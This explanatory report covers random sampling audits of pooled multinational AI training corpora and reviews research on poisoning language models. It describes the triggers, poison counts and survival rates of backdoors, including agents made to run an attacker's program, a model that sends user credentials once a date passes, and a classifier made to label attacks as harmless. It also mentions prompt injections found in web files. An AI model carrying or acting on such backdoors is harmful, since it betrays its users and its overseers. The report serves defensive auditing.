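# Random sampling audits for rare poisoned documents in AI training data

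## What would a sampling audit of shared training data look for?

In a random sampling audit of AI training data, an auditor inspects randomly chosen documents from a large collection to learn whether anyone has planted harmful material in it. Factory inspectors check batches of parts this way, and accountants check invoices. With AI, the concern is data poisoning, in which someone slips documents into the text a model learns from so that the finished model does something its developers never intended. In experiments described in the next section, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, while modern collections contain billions of documents.

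The training corpus is the collection of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and files of computer code, used to train a language model. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones; in English a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting each token from the tokens before it. The model may pick up any regularities in the corpus, including any that a poisoner planted.

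A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose a poisoner wants a future coding assistant to write insecure login routines, but only for one ministry's software. The poisoner writes a few hundred programming tutorials that each mention the internal name of the ministry's project and then give a login routine that lets in anyone who types a certain password. If the attack works, the model learns to include the flaw when the project's name appears and otherwise writes secure code.

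Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor. Developers test a finished model by scoring its answers to thousands of questions, and a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one unless the questions happen to include the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences, and testing a million of them every second would take about 32 years. Testers can guess at likely triggers, such as dates or the names of politicians and weapons, and researchers have built tools that search a model's weights for traces of a backdoor. These methods sometimes work, but they don't usually provide an estimate of the chance that a backdoor was missed. An auditor can calculate that chance from a random sample of the corpus, under assumptions that can be written down. The corpus is also where the trigger normally has to appear alongside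 the behaviour it sets off.

A sampling audit aims to find at least one poisoned document, not all of them. One confirmed case is reason enough to hold up the training run, trace where the document came from and search that source far more closely.

Finding a poisoned document would not prove that the contributor planted it, because a state could unknowingly pass on hostile text that was already in the web pages it contributed. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages for anyone to use, examined 584,107 llms.txt files (files that site owners write for AI systems) from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI that reads them.

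### Does any such shared project exist?

Several states form a consortium to train one model. Each supplies part of the corpus and will later use the model, perhaps inside its own government. A member that distrusts the others wants to inspect their data before training begins.

As of early December 2026, no group of states appears to be training a frontier model (one that rivals the world's strongest) on data its members pooled. There are proposals, a launch and some smaller projects.

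In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposed a multinational partnership to build frontier AI. It argued that American control of about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity leaves mid-sized economies unable to catch up alone. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the proposal, lists data among the resources that members would pool, along with computing power and talent.

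Governments took a step in that direction on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the lab will pool national and European computing power, data and expertise. It starts with more than €1 billion, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The consortium's legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The founders say the lab's aims go beyond large language models, so it is unclear whether it will ever train one on its members' pooled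 text.

Latam-GPT comes closer on data. Chile led the project, and Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026) describes a model based on data from different countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes its coordination between institutions as more remarkable than its technical design. But it is a regional model, and nobody presents it as a rival to the strongest systems. OpenEuroLLM, which builds open models for Europe's languages, is a consortium of 20 research institutions and companies (AI Sweden, *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty*, 2026), not of states. In March 2026 it still lacked the computing power for its final models (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

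The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* has trained models across borders in a way that would make a sampling audit difficult. On 1 September 2026 the alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, reported that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site's training data stayed where it was. The alliance plans a frontier-scale effort for summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can secure the computing power, data and money. In a project built this way, members never hold each other's sensitive documents, so they cannot sample them unless the owner lets inspectors in. A sampling audit needs at least a complete list of the documents, fixed before the sample is drawn, and the right to open any of them.

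### How large are real training corpora?

Much of the text in open training corpora comes from Common Crawl. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, about 408 terabytes uncompressed, and earlier 2026 releases ranged from 1.97 billion pages (March) to 2.3 billion (January). The monthly releases overlap a good deal, so adding up a year of them would greatly overstate the number of different pages. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 668 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, about 31% of that month's 2.16 billion pages.

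Few developers publish the full contents of a training corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of Dolma 3, the training corpus for the institute's Olmo 3 models. The web pages in Dolma 3 date from before the end of 2024. The last column below is the number of tokens divided by the number of documents.

| Source in the Dolma 3 pool | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
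| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 9.67 billion | 8.14 trillion | about 840 |
| Academic PDFs | 101 million | 972 billion | about 9,600 |
| Code from GitHub | 167 million | 137 billion | about 820 |
| Mathematical web pages | 21.4 million | 34.1 billion | about 1,600 |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX | 3.95 million | 21.4 billion | about 5,400 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.67 million | 3.69 billion | about 550 |
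| Total | 9.97 billion | 9.31 trillion | about 930 |

The developers built the web part of this pool from 252.6 billion documents in 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language (they kept only English) cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated passages out of the remaining documents brought the count to 9.7 billion. An auditor who sampled the raw crawls would spend about 96% of the effort on documents that were removed before training.

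Removing copies also constrains the poisoner. If someone submitted the same poisoned page 250 times, this pipeline would delete 249 of them. A competent poisoner therefore has to write documents that differ from one another. The audit's poison count is thus the number of distinct poisoned documents in the corpus.

The developers trained on a mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from the pool, leaving out low-quality web pages and repeating the best ones up to seven times. A poisoned page that a quality filter rated highly could pass through training seven times, while the auditor's list would count it as one document. The relevant list for an audit is the one for the mix.

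Developers call this main stage pretraining, and follow it with shorter stages on much smaller datasets. Midtraining continues the same kind of learning on selected material, such as mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Olmo 3's midtraining used 236 million documents and about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the tokens in its pretraining mix. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by training it on examples of good replies, and uses even smaller datasets. One of these is Tulu 3 SFT, which has 1.95 million documents. The institute had built it earlier for post-training and also included it in Olmo 3's midtraining pool.

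A given number of poisoned documents is harder to find by random sampling in a larger dataset, so pretraining data is the hardest to audit. If 250 documents were poisoned, they would make up one in 944,000 documents in the midtraining set, but one in 7,800 in a set as small as Tulu 3 SFT. A modest team could read enough of the smaller set to have a good chance of finding one. The right number to worry about at these later stages may not be 250.

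### The terms of a sampling audit

For example, a warehouse holds 1,000 items, 20 of which are bad. An inspector who does not know this examines 100 items chosen at random. The sampling fraction is the share of all items that the inspector examines, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

The detection probability is the chance, fixed before the audit, that the sample will contain at least one bad item and that the inspector will identify it. For example, an inspector might randomly sample 100 of 1,000 items, 20 of which are bad. Each bad item has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all 20 are left out is about 12%. If the inspector recognizes every bad item in the sample, this is the miss probability, and the detection probability is about 88%, even though only one item in fifty is bad and the inspector checks only one in ten.

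An inspector who examined all 1,000 items would be conducting a census and would find every bad item, if they could recognize bad items.

A detection probability applies only to a stated number of bad items. If the warehouse held 2 bad items instead of 20, the same sample of 100 would catch at least one only 19% of the time. The 88% figure is also easy to misread after an inspection. It describes how often this way of sampling would catch at least one of 20 bad items if they were there. An inspector who finds nothing cannot conclude that the warehouse has an 88% chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how likely the bad items were to be there in the first place, which cannot be determined from the sample alone.

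### The reference case

The example from here on is a corpus of 10 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in total. Its document count and average length are close to those of the Dolma 3 pool. This size is reasonable for a multinational project, since Dolma 3's web pages are all in English and several states would presumably want their own languages in the model. Five states, A to E, supply very unequal shares of the corpus.

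| Contributor | Documents | Share of the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 billion | 50% |
| B | 3 billion | 30% |
| C | 1.5 billion | 15% |
| D | 450 million | 4.5% |
| E | 50 million | 0.5% |

In the reference case, 250 of the 10 billion documents are poisoned, or one in 40 million, compared with one bad item in fifty in the warehouse. The auditor doesn't know this number or which state the poison came from, but the audit should be able to detect that amount. A random sample of a million documents would contain, on average, one-fortieth of a poisoned document. Having people read every document, at one minute each, would take about 83,000 working years of 2,000 hours. The calculation of the sample size needed for a given detection probability comes after the evidence on the number 250.

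For simplicity, the early calculations assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document in the sample, so the audit can fail only if the sample contains none. This is optimistic. A reader might well mistake one of the login tutorials described above for the work of a careless but honest programmer, and a screening program might do no better. A later section drops the assumption and calculates how much such mistakes weaken the audit.

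## How few poisoned documents are enough to matter?

Until late 2025, research on poisoned pretraining data mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as the 0.1% used in earlier experiments. In the reference case, that would be 10 million documents, and a random sample of a few thousand would very probably include at least one of them. The audit becomes far harder if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough regardless of the corpus's size. The evidence for this is strong for one simple kind of backdoor, but much weaker for the kinds a government would worry about most.

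### The experiment behind the number 250

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found used computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, which made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

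The planted behaviour was crude. The model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The threshold for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250 documents. Charts from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and a partner in the study, show models of the two largest sizes starting to change after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

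Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same amount of text would be about 0.000004%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents left models with a simple gibberish backdoor after pretraining, but they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. They ran a smaller check on a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. That backdoor almost disappeared after they gave the model 2,000 further examples of correct behaviour. But those examples corrected exactly the fault the researchers had planted, by answering German questions in English. A developer who doesn't know what a poisoner has planted might not include the right corrections.

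### Harder behaviours seem to need more

Souly's team left open whether a backdoor survives post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) examines this question for a far more dangerous behaviour. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The researchers wanted the trigger to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

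The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure in the bottom row is an average of three runs, and every other figure comes from a single run.

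| Poisoned documents | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.0% (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models) | 0.0% (0.6B and 1.7B) |
| 2,500 | 0.0% (0.6B and 1.7B) | 0.1% (0.6B), 1.4% (4B) |
| 50,000 | no runs | 0.6% (0.6B), 20.8% (1.7B), 0.8% (4B) |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | 13.1% (0.6B), 51.9% (1.7B), 92.7% (4B) | 2.1% (0.6B), 4.0% (1.7B), 10.5% (4B) |

Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger. On a single attempt, the 92.7% falls to 50.9% and the 10.5% to 1.8%. Hu and colleagues argue, however, that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The way the documents were written also mattered. Documents written differently, at the same 0.1% rate and with the ordinary trigger, gave only 3.2% success over 32 attempts.

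The 1.4% result matters most to an auditor because it is the clearest sign in these experiments that a few thousand documents can leave a backdoor in a finished agent. But the result is fragile, since it rests on 14 prompts out of 1,000 in one run, and twenty times as many documents gave a lower figure, which the researchers attributed to chance. Still, the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never issued it at all, so the backdoor was probably real but weak.

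The zeros in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents do not show that 250 longer documents would have failed. The poisoned documents in this study were short, about 200 tokens each, judging by the paper's rates and counts. At that length, 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment's 250 documents. The study's 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the gibberish experiment's total.

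Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can do many more runs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to make it send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026, while still doing the requested work. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 examples met that threshold, but success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only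 in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Fewer examples might still leave a backdoor that fires occasionally, too rarely to meet the 90% threshold.

At the other extreme, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed only about two dozen poisoned examples. Lelle used adapters, which are small files of extra weights that customise an existing model, to make a model label prompts as attacks or as harmless. The backdoor only had to flip this one-word answer, so that the model labelled attacks as harmless when a certain phrase came first. Adding 15 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an average success rate of 31%, and adding 23 gave 92%. On a larger model, 5 poisoned examples gave 58%.

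These results fit the idea that more complicated behaviours take more poison, but they don't prove it. None of the studies varied only the complexity of the behaviour, and other settings matter a lot. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, changing only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

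### Does the count matter, or the share?

For the reference case, this question decides whether the auditor is looking for hundreds of documents or for millions.

Within the range that researchers have tested, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, decides whether an attack works. In the gibberish experiment, the amount of clean text varied more than twentyfold across model sizes, but the extra text didn't protect the larger models. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately and also found that the poisoned count decided whether the backdoor installed, with no steady trend by share. The share did affect how well the backdoor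 stayed hidden, because most of the installed backdoors also fired on ordinary requests when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a proportion that a pretraining poisoner would never come near.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under this formula, growing the dataset from 100,000 examples to 10 billion would raise the requirement by less than a third. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this extrapolation deserves little weight. When they fitted the pretraining results, they found no dependence on dataset size.

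However, the pretraining corpus grew along with the model across the four main model sizes. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could have cancelled the effect of dilution. The cleanest test of dilution alone comes from the runs that kept model size fixed, but those varied the amount of text only fourfold. A consortium training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would use 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio in most of the experiments.

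Work on how models memorise text suggests, by contrast, that dilution helps. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models of the same size memorised them better from the smaller corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and found that a model learned almost none of them if their share of the data was below a critical level. One small model had still learned almost nothing from them after training on each biography about 3,000 times. They suggest that a model has limited capacity, and that training uses it for whatever most improves the model's predictions overall. The critical share was lower for larger models.

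It is unclear how much an auditor can infer from this about backdoors. The biographies contained more than a million separate facts, while a simple backdoor is one rule that every poisoned document repeats, so it should take up very little of a model's capacity, especially in a large model. A complicated behaviour might take up more, and the agent experiments weakly suggest that the poisoned share of the data matters in that case. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. At the 0.1% rate, the larger model was more vulnerable. These were single runs, so chance could explain the difference.

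A poisoner might also want to make a model worse in general, without any trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats this damage as a function of the share of poisoned tokens, and finds that sensitivity changes with model size and length of training. Such damage would show up in ordinary tests, so it matters less for a sampling audit.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can easily check any of this at frontier scale. The reference corpus is about 38 times as large as the biggest one in the gibberish experiment, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The auditor should still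 assume that the number of poisoned documents is what matters. That view has better support for backdoors, and if it is wrong, the auditor will have looked harder than necessary.

### Repeated documents and very long ones

In the gibberish experiment, each poisoned document went through training once. Olmo 3's training used web pages up to seven times each, so 36 poisoned pages could give a model about 250 exposures. If the attack depends on the number of exposures rather than the number of distinct documents, the auditor would have to find one of 36 documents instead of one of 250.

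None of the experiments described above tested whether 36 documents seen seven times work as well as 250 seen once, but there are reasons to think they might. In Lelle's training runs, the model saw each example five or six times, so the 23 poisoned examples that gave 92% success amounted to about 130 exposures. The *Hubble* models also memorised inserted text more easily when it was repeated. However, a model that repeatedly sees the same few documents may memorise them without learning a general rule. Hu and colleagues varied their poisoned documents so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

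Repetition could be more dangerous late in training. Wei and colleagues inserted text at different phases of training and found that models could forget it if it did not keep appearing. In the language-switching experiments, too, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Midtraining comes near the end, so if a poisoned document appears there, its effect has less time to fade. Hu and colleagues list the effect of this stage as an unknown.

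An auditor can offset repetition by drawing each document with a probability proportional to the number of times training will use it. A page used seven times in training is then seven times as likely to be sampled as a page used once. This works only if the developers have settled the training mix before the audit and disclose it.

Document length raises a similar problem. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A single document of 420,000 tokens would hold as much text as the 250 in the experiment. Training software usually cuts long documents into pieces, and at about 4,000 tokens each, this one would become roughly a hundred separate passages. It is also unknown whether these would work as well as 250 scattered documents. But a random sample of documents would almost certainly miss that one file, so the auditor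 should split very long documents into passages of ordinary length before sampling.

### Outsiders can poison a contributor's data

A state that contributes web pages may deliver poison without knowing it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then added test comments to saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through developers' data-preparation software. About 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, or about one success in 750 attempts.

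At that rate, an outsider who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. They posted nothing on live websites, and they acknowledge that defences against bots could lower the true success rate. They also suggest that outsiders may find it easier to saturate the web in languages with less text online, which matters to a consortium whose members want their own languages in the model.

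Once poisoned text is in the corpus, it still has to change the model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model was only 2.3 percentage points above a clean one. Larger models kept less of the effect through fine-tuning in these experiments, but in the agent experiments they were more likely to end up with a working backdoor. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different post-training, so it is still uncertain whether models will become harder or easier to poison as they grow.

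The test comments averaged under 40 words on otherwise ordinary pages, so an inspector who drew one might not recognise it.

### Three poison counts to design for

An audit needs a definite poison count to aim at, and the evidence suggests three.

| Poison count | Frequency in the reference corpus | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | One in 40 million | Gibberish backdoors in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters; survival through realistic post-training untested |
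| 2,500 | One in 4 million | An agent backdoor that survived post-training and fired on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts, in one run |
| 10 million (0.1% of the corpus) | One in 1,000 | Agent backdoors that fired on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another, over 32 attempts |

The last of these is the easiest for an auditor to find, but it assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of documents that are poisoned. In the agent experiments, 0.1% of the training data was about 500,000 documents. If the count matters instead, 500,000 documents might also be enough in the reference case, where they would make up only one document in 20,000. An audit designed to detect a 0.1% share could easily miss them.

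Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus would also be hard for an outsider. At the estimated success rate for web comments, an outsider would have to try to poison about 7.7 billion pages, more than three times as many as Common Crawl's October 2026 release contains. A contributor could poison its own documents directly, but to reach 0.1% of the corpus, state E would have to poison a fifth of everything it supplied.

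The main target in the reference case remains 250 poisoned documents. That number may be too low for a behaviour as complicated as taking over an agent, and repetition could make it too high for a simple one. But an audit with a good chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents has an even better chance if there are 2,500.

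## How many documents must a uniform random sample contain?

An auditor must inspect about 119 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the reference case. A sample of one million documents has a 2.5% chance of including one or more. Both figures come from a short calculation that inspectors have used for decades to check factory goods, elections and nuclear stores.

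In a uniform random sample, every document has the same chance of selection, and the auditor never draws the same one twice. We assume for now that the auditor recognises any poisoned document in the sample.

### From the exact probability to a usable formula

It is easiest to start with the chance that the audit finds nothing. The auditor draws n documents, one after another, from a corpus of N documents, d of which are poisoned. The first document is clean with probability (N − d)/N. If it was clean, N − 1 documents remain and N − d − 1 of those are clean, so the second is clean with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). The miss probability, β, is the product of n such factors:

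β = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. It is exact, but for a sample of 119 million it has 119 million factors.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, wanted a formula that election officials could work out on a pocket calculator. They used the fact that the sample and the bad items can swap places in the calculation. The auditor can ask of each poisoned document whether it landed in the sample, instead of asking of each sampled document whether it is poisoned. The first poisoned document is among the N − n unsampled ones with probability (N − n)/N. If it is, the second one is too with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through all d of them:

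β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

The value is the same as before, but now there are only 250 factors. They are also nearly identical, because subtracting 249 from a number in the billions hardly changes it. Treating them all as equal to the first gives

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Each poisoned document escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and the audit fails only if all d of them escape. To get the sample size for a chosen miss probability, take the dth root of both sides and rearrange:

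n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% detection probability, β is 0.05. The 250th root of 0.05 is about 0.98809, so the sampling fraction must be about 1 − 0.98809 = 0.01191. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that is about 119 million documents.

A Sandia Corporation report from 1959, *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, already included tables of the quantity in brackets for every value of d from 1 to 500 and for selected values up to 11,000.

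Every factor after the first is slightly smaller than (N − n)/N, so the approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss and gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. Aslam and colleagues proved that the excess is never more than −ln β documents, or about three at 95% confidence and five at 99%, which is negligible out of 119 million.

The error is easier to see in small populations. For the warehouse with 20 bad items among 1,000, the formula gives a 12.2% probability that a sample of 100 misses every bad item, and the exact figure is 11.9%. In Aslam and colleagues' example of 400 voting precincts, ten of them corrupted, the formula gives a sample size of 104 at 95%, one more than necessary. Replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2 removes that discrepancy, and they recommend this version to officials.

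### Sample sizes for the reference case

The table applies the calculation to the three poison counts from the previous section.

| Detection probability | 250 poisoned | 2,500 poisoned | 10 million poisoned (0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27.7 million | 2.8 million | 693 |
| 90% | 91.7 million | 9.2 million | 2,302 |
| 95% | 119 million | 12.0 million | 2,995 |
| 99% | 183 million | 18.4 million | 4,603 |

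The last column matches a table that the US Food Safety and Inspection Service publishes for its own sampling. For violations in 0.1% of a population, *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* also gives 2,302, 2,995 and 4,603 samples.

At one minute per document, reading 119 million documents would take nearly 1,000 working years. A census would take 83,000 years, but no team of human readers will get through even the sample. Each tenfold cut in the miss probability requires about 91 million more documents, so raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the work, and reaching 99.9% would take about 273 million documents.

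An auditor who believes that a poisoner needs 0.1% of the corpus would inspect 2,995 documents and stop. If the 500,000 documents behind the strongest agent backdoor were also enough in a corpus of 10 billion, that sample would have only a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 60,000 inspections. That is still manageable, and the larger sample guards against the possibility that a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

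### A fixed share and a fixed count

When the sampling fraction is small, the miss probability is close to e^(−dn/N), where dn/N is the average number of poisoned documents in a sample of this size. If that average is 3, the miss probability is about 5%, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. This gives the "rule of three", which says that 95% detection requires a sample large enough to contain three poisoned documents on average. In the reference case, one document in 40 million is poisoned, so the rule gives a sample of 120 million documents, within 1% of the better formula's result. For 99% detection, the average has to be 4.6. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, suggests calling this the "rule of five" because it is easier to remember.

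Whether the audit is practical depends on whether the poisoned documents make up a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number. If a share f is poisoned, the audit needs a sample of about 3/f documents regardless of corpus size, while if a fixed number d is poisoned, it needs about 3N/d, which grows in proportion to the corpus size N.

| Corpus size | Sample for 95% if 0.1% is poisoned | Sample for 95% if 250 documents are poisoned |
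| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2,950 | 1,190 |
| 10 million | 2,994 | 119,000 |
| 1 billion | 2,995 | 11.9 million |
| 10 billion | 2,995 | 119 million |

The middle column surprises many people. Rivest illustrates it with well-mixed sand. If a certain fraction of the grains are black, a handful will probably contain a black one, whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach. Wendelberger found the same thing with exact calculations in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*. To detect defects in 3% of the items with 95% confidence, an inspector needs to sample 63 items from a population of 100, but only 99 from any population between 15,000 and 10 million.

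In the right-hand column, the number of poisoned documents is instead fixed at 250, so the required sample size depends heavily on the size of the corpus. If a consortium doubles its corpus by adding clean text, its auditor needs a sample twice as large, even though the poisoner has added no more documents.

When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the auditor should therefore set the sample size as a fraction of the dataset. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, tabulate the chance of drawing at least one of ten bad items when the auditor inspects 10% of a dataset. The chance is 65.3% for a dataset of 1,000 items and 65.1% for one of 10,000.

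Checking a fixed percentage, a common audit rule, also works better for a large training corpus than for a small county's election. California required its election officials to check 1% of precincts. Aslam and colleagues objected that a flat 1% is justified only when there are at least 300 bad items to find, which is a serious problem in a county with 400 precincts. In a corpus of any realistic size with 250 poisoned documents, a 1% sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one. But if the corpus has 10 billion documents, that sample contains 100 million.

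### The same problem in stored data

This contrast also arises in checking remotely stored files. Suppose a company pays a storage provider to keep a large file and wants to check, without downloading it, that the provider hasn't lost or deleted any of it. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed spot checks. The company divides the file into blocks, computes a short cryptographic tag for each, and sends both to the provider. Later the company names some blocks at random, and the provider must return a proof that it can compute only if it still has them.

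In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of their paper, Ateniese and colleagues calculate that if a provider has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. A file a million times as large, with the same share corrupted, would need almost the same number of checks. FSIS gives 459 for a 1% violation rate. On a 64-megabyte file, sampling cut the time for a check from 1.8 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

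That works well against a provider who deletes data to save money, since deleting a handful of blocks saves almost nothing, but it works badly when a small change can do serious damage. Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008), in *Robust Remote Data Checking*, note that changing a single bit may destroy an encrypted file, and that spot checks cannot detect such a small change.

Their remedy is to make small amounts of damage harmless. Before storing the file, the owner adds redundant blocks that can be used to rebuild missing ones. In a simple version, two extra blocks for every four original ones let the owner recover any two that are lost. The owner also scrambles and encrypts the extra blocks so an attacker can't tell which blocks protect which. To do lasting harm, the attacker must then destroy a sizeable share of the file, which a spot check easily catches. Ateniese and colleagues report that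 this improved the guarantee by eight orders of magnitude for reasonable settings.

This remedy can't be applied directly to a training corpus. The redundant blocks restore a file to what its owner first stored, but a poisoned document was already poisoned when it arrived, so it has no clean original. A training method that made a few hundred poisoned documents harmless would have a similar effect, because the poisoner would have to plant many more, and every tenfold increase in the number of poisoned documents cuts the necessary sample about tenfold.

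### Small datasets are much easier

For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the required sample grows in proportion to the dataset, so small datasets are much easier to audit than pretraining data. If 250 of 100,000 post-training examples are poisoned, an auditor needs to inspect only about 1,190 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, that takes about 20 hours. If 250 of a million examples are poisoned, the auditor needs to inspect about 11,900, which takes about 200 hours. A small team could finish that in a week or two.

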